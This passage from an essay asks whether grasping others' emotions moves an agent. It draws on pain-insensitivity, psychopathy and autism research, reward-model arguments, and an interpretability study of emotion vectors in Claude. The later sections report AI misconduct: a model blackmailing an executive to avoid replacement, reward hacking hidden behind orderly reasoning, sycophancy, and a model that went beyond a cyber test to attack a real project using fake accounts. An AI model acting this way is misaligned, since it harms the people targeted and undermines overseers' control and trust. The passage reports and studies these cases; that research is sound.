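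In one task, the patients rated the pain of situations described in words. Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006) gives the examples of a mosquito bite and having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. In another, they judged pain from people's faces. They did about as well as the comparison group on both tasks. The third task used video clips of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a bar and a boxer badly straining an ankle, in which nobody's face was visible and nobody cried out. The patients rated the pain in these clips significantly lower than other people did, varied more in their ratings, and found the clips less unpleasant to watch.

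The difference between the tasks matters for predicting values in new cases. People commonly hear that drilling a tooth hurts, and a grimace shows that somebody is in pain. The gymnast's fall provides neither cue, so the observer has to judge from the fall itself how much it would hurt. Most people can probably draw on their own falls, but the patients had to rely on what they knew about falls and injuries, and they underestimated the pain.

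Among patients who cannot feel pain, those who scored higher on a questionnaire about sharing other people's emotions rated others' pain higher. The scores made no such difference among people who can feel pain. Danziger and colleagues conclude that people who have never felt pain can recognize and empathize with it in others, but may greatly underestimate it when there are no emotional cues, unless they are unusually empathetic.

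In 2009, Danziger and colleagues scanned the brains of thirteen patients who can't feel pain and thirteen healthy people while they saw body parts being injured and faces in pain. Jarrett (2009), in *The empathic powers of those who can’t feel pain*, reports that two regions often associated with pain, the insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, responded in both groups. In the patients, this activity can't have been a replay of their own pain. The researchers suggest that it reflected how upsetting the sights were, and that the patients may have drawn on other kinds of suffering, such as grief or being left out.

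If the insula can respond to an injury in somebody who has never felt pain, its response in the study of disgusted faces doesn't prove that the observers felt disgust. The argument for mirroring then has to rely on the evidence from patients with Huntington's disease.

In healthy people, but not in the patients, stronger activity in these regions went with stronger physical arousal. Among the patients only, those with higher empathy scores showed more activity in regions involved in taking another person's perspective. The patients may have been deliberately working out feelings that healthy people recognize with the help of their own bodily responses.

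Most people sometimes recognize pain they have never felt. MarcoLoggia, a pain researcher quoted in Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*, asks how people can empathize with a dog that has hurt its tail, or how a man can understand menstrual pain. People can see that the dog is suffering without ever having had a tail, but it probably helps to have suffered in some way. The patients had suffered in other ways and knew what it was to want something to stop, so their success doesn't show that someone who had never minded anything could judge pain as well as they did.

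### Psychopathy

People with psychopathy are the usual example of understanding others without caring about them. Psychologists diagnose it with an interview-based checklist of 20 traits, including superficial charm, lack of remorse and poor self-control. They score each trait from 0 to 2, and in the United States a total of 30 or more counts as psychopathy. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* (Chang, Tillem and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 1 percent of the population and 15 to 25 percent of adult prisoners meet this standard. Most prisoners who repeatedly harm others therefore don't have psychopathy, and findings about one group may not apply to the other.

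People who feel nothing for others have a reputation for charming and deceiving people, which suggests that they can still read others well. If they can, they would be good evidence that Nora's manager could follow her reasons and remain unmoved. Across many studies, Chang and colleagues found no sign that they do worse than other people on tests of what somebody believes or intends. The results are more mixed for tests of what somebody feels.

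#### What they can do and what they do unprompted

Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018) asked whether people with psychopathy take another person's perspective automatically as well as deliberately. They gave prisoners a version of Dana Samson's task, which shows a human figure and some discs. On some trials the prisoners reported how many discs the figure could see, and on others how many they could see themselves.

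Prisoners with more psychopathic traits were as good as the others at reporting the figure's view. But when they reported their own view and the figure saw a different number of discs, prisoners high in psychopathy slowed down significantly less than the others. Chang and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the prison study, conclude that people with psychopathy can take someone's perspective but tend not to do so unless they have a reason.

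This could help a manipulator. If a manager took Nora's perspective only when he wanted to predict her, her concerns would be less likely to intrude on his plans. But the task may measure something more general than mindreading. Chang and colleagues mention that people with psychopathy have broader difficulty attending to several streams of information at once. Someone concentrating narrowly on counting discs might ignore the figure for the same reason he would ignore a flashing light.

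Meffert and colleagues (2013) found a similar pattern in the brain. They scanned people who were watching clips of a hand being hurt, then scanned the same people while they experienced what the clips showed. When participants simply watched, those with psychopathy showed less overlap than other people between their brain activity while watching and during their own pain. When the researchers asked them to imagine what the person in the clip was feeling, the overlap was similar to other people's.

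This suggests that people with psychopathy can respond to another's pain but usually don't. Chang and colleagues call that interpretation somewhat speculative because it rests entirely on brain activity. The study of people who can't feel pain is another reason for caution, because regions associated with pain responded in them too. Overlapping activity may show only that the prisoners were thinking about how bad the injury was, not that they felt any of it.

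#### Where they have trouble

The idea that someone can read other people perfectly without caring about them fits the results of simple tests better than those of complicated ones. In one study, adolescents with strong callous-unemotional traits, which include a lack of guilt and empathy, watched a 15-minute film of a dinner party and were worse than other adolescents at judging what the characters felt. In another study, adults with psychopathy could tell from a cartoon that one character loved something, but struggled when they also had to track what a second character loved.

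Chang and colleagues suspect that people with psychopathy can compensate by making an effort until there is too much to follow. They also point out that the film shows a white, middle-class dinner party, which may put some participants at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to empathy.

In *Thinking about Others' Minds*, Roberts, McCrory and colleagues (2020) showed a shortened version of this film to 81 boys aged 11 to 16. Twenty-eight had serious conduct problems and strong callous-unemotional traits, 26 had conduct problems without such strong traits, and 27 had neither. The callous group did worst at judging what the characters thought and felt. But when the boys described a good friend in writing, the three groups mentioned the friend's thoughts and feelings about equally often. The groups also gave similar answers about what other children would think of them if they treated somebody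 badly.

Of these results, the last is closest to Nora's case, because it concerns other people's moral verdicts. The callous boys could predict that their peers would disapprove, but any schoolboy knows that people disapprove of bullying, much as everybody knows that drilling a tooth hurts. They had trouble with the film, which required them to form a picture of four unfamiliar people and revise it as the evening went on.

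Fear is a more direct problem for the usual example. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* summarizes evidence that people with psychopathy feel less fear than others and are worse at recognizing it in faces, bodies and voices. If so, psychopathy includes a paired deficit of the kind Goldman and Sripada described, in which people are worse at recognizing a feeling they have less of, as simulation theory predicts.

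Psychopathic traits also vary among people outside prison. In *Dissecting empathy*, Lockwood, Bird and colleagues (2013) measured psychopathic and autistic traits in 110 healthy adults. To test their understanding of what others are thinking, participants described short animations in which two triangles seemed to trick or coax each other. They also rated how emotional faces made them feel. The table gives the correlations. A negative number means that people with more of the trait scored lower.

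| Trait | Understanding the triangles | Sharing the emotion in faces |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic traits | −0.05 | −0.26 |
| Autistic traits | −0.21 | −0.10 |

Lockwood and colleagues read this as a double dissociation, with psychopathic traits affecting shared feeling and autistic traits affecting understanding. The pattern fits that reading, but the correlations are small, with psychopathic traits accounting for about 7 percent of the variation in shared feeling. The study had only 110 people, so chance could also explain why shared feeling correlated more strongly with psychopathic traits than with autistic ones. Recognizing that one triangle is tricking another also doesn't require much understanding of what either wants.

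#### Why the example proves less than it seems to

Even if people with psychopathy read others perfectly, that wouldn't show that a predictor can do without the capacity to evaluate ends, because they want money, power and excitement and have to choose between them. A swindler who gives up a quick profit today so that he can take more from the same couple next year has weighed one thing he wants against another. He knows what it is like to have conflicting desires, though he may weigh them badly, since people with psychopathy are often impulsive.

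He may never have cared about a stranger's safety, but he has wanted two things and been unable to have both, so he has some idea of what Nora's choice is like. He still has to learn which ends she has and how strongly she holds them. A machine with no ends of its own would also have to learn what it is to have conflicting ends, or find some way to predict her without knowing it.

The example is also uncertain evidence that people can understand a feeling they don't have. If Meffert and colleagues are right, people with psychopathy can call up a response to another's pain when they have a reason to. A swindler deceiving a victim has such a reason, and he may be simulating the victim's hopes and fears just when he seems coldest.

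A swindler might succeed without much insight into people. Chang and colleagues reason that conning someone requires deliberate empathy, but he can try the same story on fifty people and drop anyone who becomes suspicious. We hear about the people who gave him their savings but seldom about those who hung up. To find out how well swindlers read people, researchers would have to count the failures too.

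The studies give better support to the view that a person can weigh someone else's ends without being moved by them. The prisoners took the figure's perspective when they needed to and otherwise largely ignored it, and the callous boys knew what their peers would think of them. These tests are modest, since discs on a wall don't give anyone a motive to act. But people with psychopathy also harm others whom they evidently understand at least in part. Together, these findings make it hard to believe that understanding someone's ends always brings much concern for them.

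### Autistic and non-autistic people reading each other

Psychologists long described autistic people as having trouble reading other minds, and mostly tested them on the minds of people who weren't autistic. In 2012, the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued that autistic and non-autistic people misread each other because they experience the world differently. He called this the double empathy problem.

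If he is right, two autistic people should understand each other better than an autistic and a non-autistic person do. Simulation theory gives a reason to expect this, because one's own mind is a better model of a similar mind. A theory-theorist can expect it too, since people who spend time with others like themselves learn more about such people.

In 2020, Catherine Crompton and colleagues used a version of the game of telephone to test how well autistic and non-autistic people pass information to each other. A story was passed from person to person along chains of eight people. All-autistic chains preserved as much of the story as all-non-autistic ones, while mixed chains lost more. But the study had only nine chains, with 72 people in total.

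In 2025, Crompton and colleagues published a much larger test with 311 people, and this time the mixed chains passed on information as well as the others. People still tended to feel more at ease with partners of their own kind, so the mismatch may affect how well people get along more than how well they share information.

The larger study is evidence against the claim that a mismatch makes it harder to pass on information. It is also evidence against the older idea that autistic people communicate badly, since the autistic chains did as well as the non-autistic ones. But retelling a story mostly requires listening, remembering and speaking clearly. Someone could do it well without being able to tell what their partner wanted or how their partner would choose between two things. A better test of Milton's idea for Nora's case would have autistic and non-autistic people predict each other's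 decisions when loyalties conflict.

### What these cases show about other kinds of mind

Each of these groups still had many other feelings to help make up for what was missing. People who can't feel pain still grieve, and people with psychopathy still want things. Even someone who had lost both fear and disgust would know what it was like for something to matter. So the fact that people without pain can still judge it in others doesn't show that a machine without any feelings could judge them all.

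The patients also had help from other people. Someone who has never felt pain grows up among people who cry out, complain and explain what hurts. A language model gets an enormous amount of this kind of help, since people have written about nearly everything that hurts, frightens or disgusts them. The patients' normal ratings of situations described in words suggest that such information helps a great deal in familiar cases. Their results can't show whether it would be enough for someone with no feelings at all, because the patients had other feelings as well as help from other people.

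The patients' failures show what people lose along with a feeling, but they also leave open what a machine could learn without it. Patients who misread disgusted faces have lost a method that people normally rely on, and may have had little reason to develop another. A machine that never had the method might have learned a different one from the start, using far more faces than any person sees. The patients who underestimated the pain of a fall shown without sound might also have improved with practice if someone had told them after each clip how much it had really hurt.

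Testing the necessity claim on humans would require someone who had never wanted anything for its own sake. Such a person probably could not take part in an experiment, because they would have no reason to answer the questions.

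## Whether a language model's grasp of human emotion stays apart from its own conduct

Language models learn about feelings in a different order from people. A child has been hurt and frightened many times before she can follow a story about someone else's fear. A language model first learns to predict text, much of it about people who are afraid, guilty or in love, and its developers train it to act as an assistant only later. Carlsmith thinks that concepts learned this early are likely to shape the system's later motivations. Anyone who wanted a machine to replace Nora's manager would have to hope that this is wrong, because the machine would need to predict how guilty Nora would feel about naming her colleague without this affecting how it treated her.

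### Two predictions

Writers on AI risk made opposite predictions about whether an AI's understanding of emotion would affect its conduct before anyone could test them. Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argues that some concern for others arises by default in an agent that learns from experience what is good for it. The agent has a world model, which compresses what it perceives into an internal code, and a reward model, which learns to predict from that code how rewarding a situation will be. Since the agent can't try every situation, the reward model has to generalize. A good world model will give similar codes to "I am in pain" and "she is in pain," because storing separate versions of every concept for oneself and others would take about twice the space and data. The reward model may then treat her pain as bad, although it has learned only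 from the agent's own pain.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces social instincts, objected in the discussion below the essay that more learning would remove the effect. Suppose the agent's only reward comes from eating chocolate. When it sees somebody else eating chocolate, its reward model predicts a reward, but none arrives. Each such error corrects the model, until it no longer predicts a reward when somebody else eats chocolate.

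A small calculation shows how both could be right. Suppose the reward model adds up one weight for chocolate being eaten, one for the eater being oneself, and one for the eater being someone else. All three start at zero, and each error changes the weights involved by equal amounts. Eating chocolate is worth 10.

| What the agent has learned from | Chocolate | Oneself | Someone else | Predicted reward when it eats | Predicted reward when another eats |
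|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own eating | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Its own eating and other people's | 3.3 | 6.7 | −3.3 | 10 | 0 |

The first row shows Millidge's prediction, in which the agent values another's chocolate half as much as its own, even though it has never gained anything from another's chocolate. The second row shows Byrnes's prediction. The two situations still have something in common, and the shared weight is still positive, but the agent no longer cares whether anyone else eats. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes makes the general claim that a desire lasts only if it captures a real pattern in the rewards, and that otherwise the brain soon unlearns it.

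Some spillover could survive where the agent has little experience. If the third weight applied to one particular person rather than to other people in general, the agent would still expect 3.3 from watching a stranger eat. Byrnes accepts that adults feel for each other, so something must protect these feelings from correction. He suggests that the brain can detect when it is simulating someone else's feelings and then withhold the error signal. Millidge replied that people do lose a good deal of empathy with age and exposure, and that the brain may turn what is left into shared happiness or pleasure at a rival's misfortune, depending on who the other person is. He conceded that strong optimization would probably remove the effect.

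The two disagree less than they seem to, since both think that lasting concern needs something besides an overlap between self and other. Millidge says that modeling someone's mind doesn't require empathy. His example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes its expected reward with unlimited computing power. AIXI could simulate a person's mental state perfectly to exploit it, and feel nothing about the person's distress.

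People can learn to care about someone whose happiness has been good for them. USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, describes experiments in which people learned to associate a cartoon character's happiness with rewards of their own. When they later chose gift cards for the character, those who had learned the association were more likely to pick a card it liked, or at least hesitated longer before picking another, even when the character's favorite meant losing points. This fits Byrnes's view of how desires begin. Testing his view of how they end would require having people repeatedly give up points for the character's happiness and seeing how soon they stopped.

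### How much has to be added

Sotala (2023), in *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, is more hopeful about machines. People simulate each other all the time, as when two people moving a table each take the nearer end without speaking. Sotala suggests that caring about a person is the same simulation plus a component that makes it feel good when the simulated person gets what they want. If so, a machine that simulates people well enough to follow their instructions would already have most of what it needs to care about them.

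Nora's table of weights gives some support to this. Once the manager has the probabilities, searching for the outcome Nora would want takes no more machinery than searching for the one that keeps her quiet. But an equally small addition would use the same table against her, so the one that helps her needn't come by default.

Nate Soares, whose essay on niceness Sotala partly answers, doubts that a machine would get the right addition without help. He thinks that human kindness depends on many details of our ancestors' lives and of how our brains work, perhaps including our use of the same machinery to model other people and ourselves. A mind built differently would differ in those details, so its version of kindness might tolerate things that we wouldn't, or give way under pressures that don't affect us. Sotala grants that people rely on being alike to understand each other, and points out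 that language models simulate people decently without being built like them. This is a good answer to doubts about whether a machine can simulate people, but Soares's doubt is about whether it would care about them as we do.

Language models also don't fit Millidge's argument very well. His agent starts with rewards of its own and extends them to others. A model learning to predict text has no such rewards to extend. It learns what Nora and thousands of other characters would do when frightened, and the assistant comes later as one more character, so if anything carries over, it should be from the other characters to the assistant.

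### How researchers found 171 emotions

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, examined whether Claude Sonnet 4.5's grasp of human emotion affects its own conduct. Their employer, Anthropic, makes the model. They started with 171 words for emotions, such as "afraid," "blissful" and "vindictive." For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories, twelve on each of 100 topics, about a character who felt that emotion. The stories couldn't use the word or a direct synonym, so they had to convey the emotion through what the character did, said and thought.

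The researchers then ran the stories through the model and recorded its activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes at each word on the way to predicting the next. For each emotion e they calculated

v(e) = (average activation in stories about e) − (average activation across all the emotions)

The researchers then removed from the result the directions in which activations vary most in unemotional text. This left an emotion vector, which is a direction in the model's internal space. The vector is more active at a word when the activations there point further in that direction.

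The vectors respond to what a text means, not only to its vocabulary. In one test, a user wrote that they felt great after taking some Tylenol and asked for help getting more. The researchers changed only the dose. The "terrified" vector was more active at 8,000 milligrams, which is life-threatening, than at 1,000, although the user sounded just as cheerful. Similar emotions have similar vectors, and the main differences between the vectors correspond to how pleasant and how intense people find the emotions.

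We should expect all of this in a system that has to predict what frightened people will do. Yudkowsky's paperclip machine would have the same sort of knowledge about us. The researchers next asked whether the vectors also affect the model's behavior when it responds as itself.

### What the model prefers

They drew up 64 activities and had the model choose between every pair, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 choices. From these they gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. To "be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and to "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" scored 583. The model's stated preferences are therefore quite unlike those of the swindler with the nonexistent mine.

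The emotion vectors predicted these scores. Across the 64 activities, the model tended to prefer those that more strongly activated the "blissful" vector when it read about them (a correlation of 0.71), and to disfavor those that more strongly activated the "hostile" vector (−0.74).

To test whether the vectors influence the model's choices or only correlate with them, the researchers used steering, which meant adding a vector to the model's activations while it read the descriptions of half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that had won half of its comparisons would now win about 77 percent of them with "blissful" and about 15 percent with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors they tried, the ones that had predicted the model's preferences best also changed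 them most, with a correlation of 0.85.

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested an earlier version of the model, which its developers had not yet trained to be an assistant. This version ranked the activities in much the same way as the assistant, except that the later training had made the assistant less willing to do harmful ones. Most of the assistant's preferences therefore seem to come from text about people, as Carlsmith would expect, with some corrections by the developers.

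### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

The researchers then steered the model in tests of misconduct. In one, it plays an email assistant at an invented company and reads in the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of the model for this test because the released version too often identifies the scenario as a test. In another test, the model has to write a program that adds up lists of numbers faster than any honest method can, but a shortcut happens to work for the lists in the test. Using such a shortcut is called reward hacking.

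The table shows how often the model misbehaved in one version of each test. The added vector was only 5 percent as long as a typical activation.

| Steering | Blackmailed the executive | Cheated on the program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, cheating rose from about 5 percent with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70 percent with equally strong steering toward it. When the researchers turned "calm" down, the model's text included capitals and questions about whether it was supposed to cheat, but when they turned "desperate" up, the model could cheat just as much while its reasoning stayed orderly and gave a reader no reason for suspicion.

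Other emotions had effects that one might expect in a person. A little anger made blackmail more likely, but a lot made it less likely, because the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Less nervousness made it blackmail more often and with fewer scruples. Happiness and sadness both reduced blackmail, so an emotion's effect didn't depend only on whether it was pleasant.

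Steering the model toward "happy," "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with people when it shouldn't have. When a user believed that their paintings foretold disasters, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence and proposed a way to test the belief. Steered toward "loving," it praised the user's gift and recommended painting sunrises. Steering away from these emotions reduced the sycophancy but made the model harsh.

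### Whose emotion it is

These results suggest that the model's knowledge of characters' emotions affects how the assistant behaves. The researchers extracted the vectors from stories about other people, and the same vectors changed the assistant's choices, honesty and manners. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector became active when the model read the executive's plea to a colleague to keep the affair secret, and again when the model considered its own replacement and decided to threaten him. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, compares the model to a method actor, whose ideas about a character's feelings affect the performance.

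Another of the study's findings points the other way. The researchers had a model write conversations between a person and an AI assistant, each assigned a random emotion. They then compared how Claude represented the person's emotion and the assistant's while either was speaking. Claude represented the current speaker's emotion along one set of directions and the other party's along another. For any given emotion, the two directions are nearly at right angles.

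When the directions for two emotions are nearly orthogonal, the model can represent one emotion without changing its representation of the other. Suppose a later part of the network responds to an activation's component along u, the direction for the speaker's fear. Adding an amount a along w, the direction for the other party's fear, changes that component by a(u·w), which is close to zero when u and w are nearly orthogonal. The assistant can therefore represent a user's terror and still answer calmly.

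A language model's grasp of human emotion does seem to stay apart from its own conduct. For eight messages that called for a reply in a different mood from the user's, the researchers compared the vectors at the end of the message with those just before the reply. The correlation was only 0.11. The vectors just before the reply predicted its tone much better, with a correlation of 0.87. Whatever the user felt, the "loving" vector became more active before the assistant replied.

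This separation, which one might call quarantine, depends on who is speaking and doesn't protect the assistant in particular. When the user is speaking, the speaker's directions represent the user's emotions and the other set represents the assistant's. When the assistant's turn comes, Claude seems to represent the assistant's emotions in the speaker's directions. The researchers found much the same directions using conversations between characters called Person 1 and Person 2. The separation works like the word "I," which refers to whoever is talking, and resembles Gordon's account of imagining being Nora, in which "I" comes to refer to her.

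The researchers can't rule out that their method missed representations specific to the assistant's emotions. The directions for the other party also seem to include some information about how the speaker might react to that party's feelings. Another person's fear could therefore affect the model's reply, although more as concern or irritation than as fear.

Millidge was right, then, that a learning system would not store every emotion twice, once for itself and once for everybody else, and Byrnes was right that it would learn to distinguish two people's feelings when those feelings call for different responses. But the study doesn't test the mechanism they were arguing about, because a model trained to predict text learns by correcting its predictions of what people write next, not its expectations about its own rewards. People in stories and letters often respond to each other's suffering,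 so this training doesn't push the model to unlearn that response.

### Whether this counts as being moved

Steering an emotion concept that a system uses for prediction doesn't prove that the system has the emotion. Making a novelist think harder about desperation would lead the characters to do more desperate things, but it wouldn't show that the novelist was desperate. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behavior modeled on those of people under the influence of an emotion, and they leave open whether Claude feels anything.

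Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, takes the objection further, using conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for deciding when an internal state of a language model represents something. One condition, use, requires that the state affect what the model does. Zare thinks the steering experiments show this only in a weak form. Fear changes what an animal notices, remembers and is ready to do, all together, and nobody has shown that the "afraid" vector coordinates so much. Nor has anyone systematically tested whether the emotion vectors stay the same when somebody rewords a text without changing its meaning.

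Zare holds that a lasting emotional character would also require a body, or something like one, to give the system a stake in what happens, a history in which emotional episodes accumulate, and a model of itself that ties this history to stable values. Claude's emotion vectors don't provide the history. They follow whatever emotion matters for the next few words, and the researchers found no convincing evidence of a lasting record of how a character feels when they looked for one. A person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a funny sentence, but the model may only appear to stay sad, by consulting the earlier conversation at every word.

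These are good reasons not to credit Claude with an emotional life. They matter less to whether Claude is moved, in the sense that a value judgment changes what it is inclined to do. The novelist's desperate character can't email anyone. The assistant is also a character, but it answers users and runs programs, so whatever changes the character changes what happens to them. Even if the desperation behind the threat was only functional, an executive who received it would still have reason to worry.

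A more serious gap is that an emotion isn't a value judgment. To be moved in the relevant sense, the model would have to conclude that Nora ought to report the fault and become less willing to silence her as a result. Acting desperately when "desperate" is turned up doesn't show that. The result for nervousness comes closest to showing it. Without steering, the model showed some concern about the ethics of blackmail even when it committed it. With less nervousness, it showed little concern and blackmailed more, so something like moral hesitation may have been holding it back. However, the less nervous model also argued that the blackmail was justified. Its judgment changed along with its conduct, and the result doesn't show which change caused the other.

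The experiments also don't show how much a model's representation of other people's emotions affects its own conduct when researchers aren't manipulating that representation. The "desperate" vector was more active in the versions of the blackmail test that produced more blackmail, but the versions that sound more desperate may also contain a worse threat to the assistant. A better test would keep the threat the same and change only the executive's emails, so that he begs in one version and is composed in another. If the assistant blackmailed him more often when he begged, it would be acting on his desperation as if it were its own.

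That result would not support the hope that understanding people will make machines kinder, since the man's despair would have made the model more dangerous to him. As Scheler pointed out about cruelty, catching a feeling is different from caring about the person who has it. A machine that caught Nora's fear of losing her friends might push harder for silence because of it. The "loving" vector is a better candidate for care, but turning it up led the model to encourage a frightened person's delusion.

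### Removing the difference on purpose

In 2024, Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at the company AE Studio tried to bring self and other closer together by training. They began with simple game-playing agents and then moved on to language models. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, they gave the models pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they were about the model or about somebody else, and adjusted the models to reduce the distance between the two sets of activations:

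L = ‖h(self) − h(other)‖²

They tested the result with a story in which a burglar asks the model which room contains the more valuable object. The share of misleading answers fell from 73.6 to 17.2 percent in a model with 7 billion parameters. It fell from 100 to 9.3 percent in a model with 27 billion, and from 100 to 2.7 percent in one with 78 billion.

The method directly challenges Byrnes's objection. In the chocolate example, learning could separate the two cases because their features differed. Without those differences, the agent has to predict the same reward whoever eats. If it sees both cases equally often, it will settle on 5 and be wrong every time. The overlap therefore makes the agent's model of the world less accurate, and further training for accuracy would tend to restore the difference. The researchers reported only a small loss of ability, but their tests didn't require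 anything like predicting Nora's choice.

It is also unclear what the method changed. A model that tells a burglar where the valuables are may have become more honest, or it may have stopped tracking the difference between the burglar's goal and its own. The later study of Claude raises another doubt. This training was supposed to weaken the boundary between the assistant and everybody else, but if other models also sort emotions by who is speaking, they may not distinguish people by that boundary.

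### Calling an act harmful and doing it anyway

Although the emotion study shows a model's knowledge about people affecting its conduct, in a July 2026 incident a model's judgment about people failed to affect what it did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well Claude Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model, could carry out cyberattacks. The model was supposed to attack only a simulated network, but the testers had left its internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, AISI (2026) reports, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The attempt caused no harm.

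The fake accounts are manipulation in the ordinary sense. Inventing several people who want the same thing can only help if the target minds disappointing them, so the model was relying on how maintainers respond to other people. It didn't need to understand this particular maintainer, since the tactic is common enough that the model could have learned it from text.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. They found that the model frequently attacked even in cases where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. While attacking, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. But a factual mistake is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the model often gave a different answer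 when the researchers asked it directly.

The model appears to be the amoralist Brink asked us to take seriously, who knows that an act is wrong and does it anyway. An internalist could reply that the model was only reporting what people would call harmful, which Hare called the "inverted commas" use of a moral word. The model may also have had a motive to hold back but a stronger one to finish the task. Or it may never have made the judgment during the attack, since the researchers asked it the question separately. People, too, can talk sensibly about honesty at dinner and not think about it at work the next day.

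The model may have made bad excuses to escape the pressure of its own judgment about harming somebody, by changing its view of the facts, much as Nora's manager might tell himself that the brake will probably hold. Without that pressure, it would have had no need to persuade itself that nobody was there. But the model was also trained on many examples of people making excuses, and it may produce excuses where people would, without any such pressure.

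Researchers could try to separate these readings by asking the model, in the same run and just before it acts, whether real people would be harmed. If it attacked less often after answering yes, the earlier failure would have been one of attention, and the judgment, once made, would have some effect on what the model does. If it attacked as often as before and stopped making excuses, it would be a much better example than any human psychopath of a mind that can make a judgment about other people and not be moved by it.
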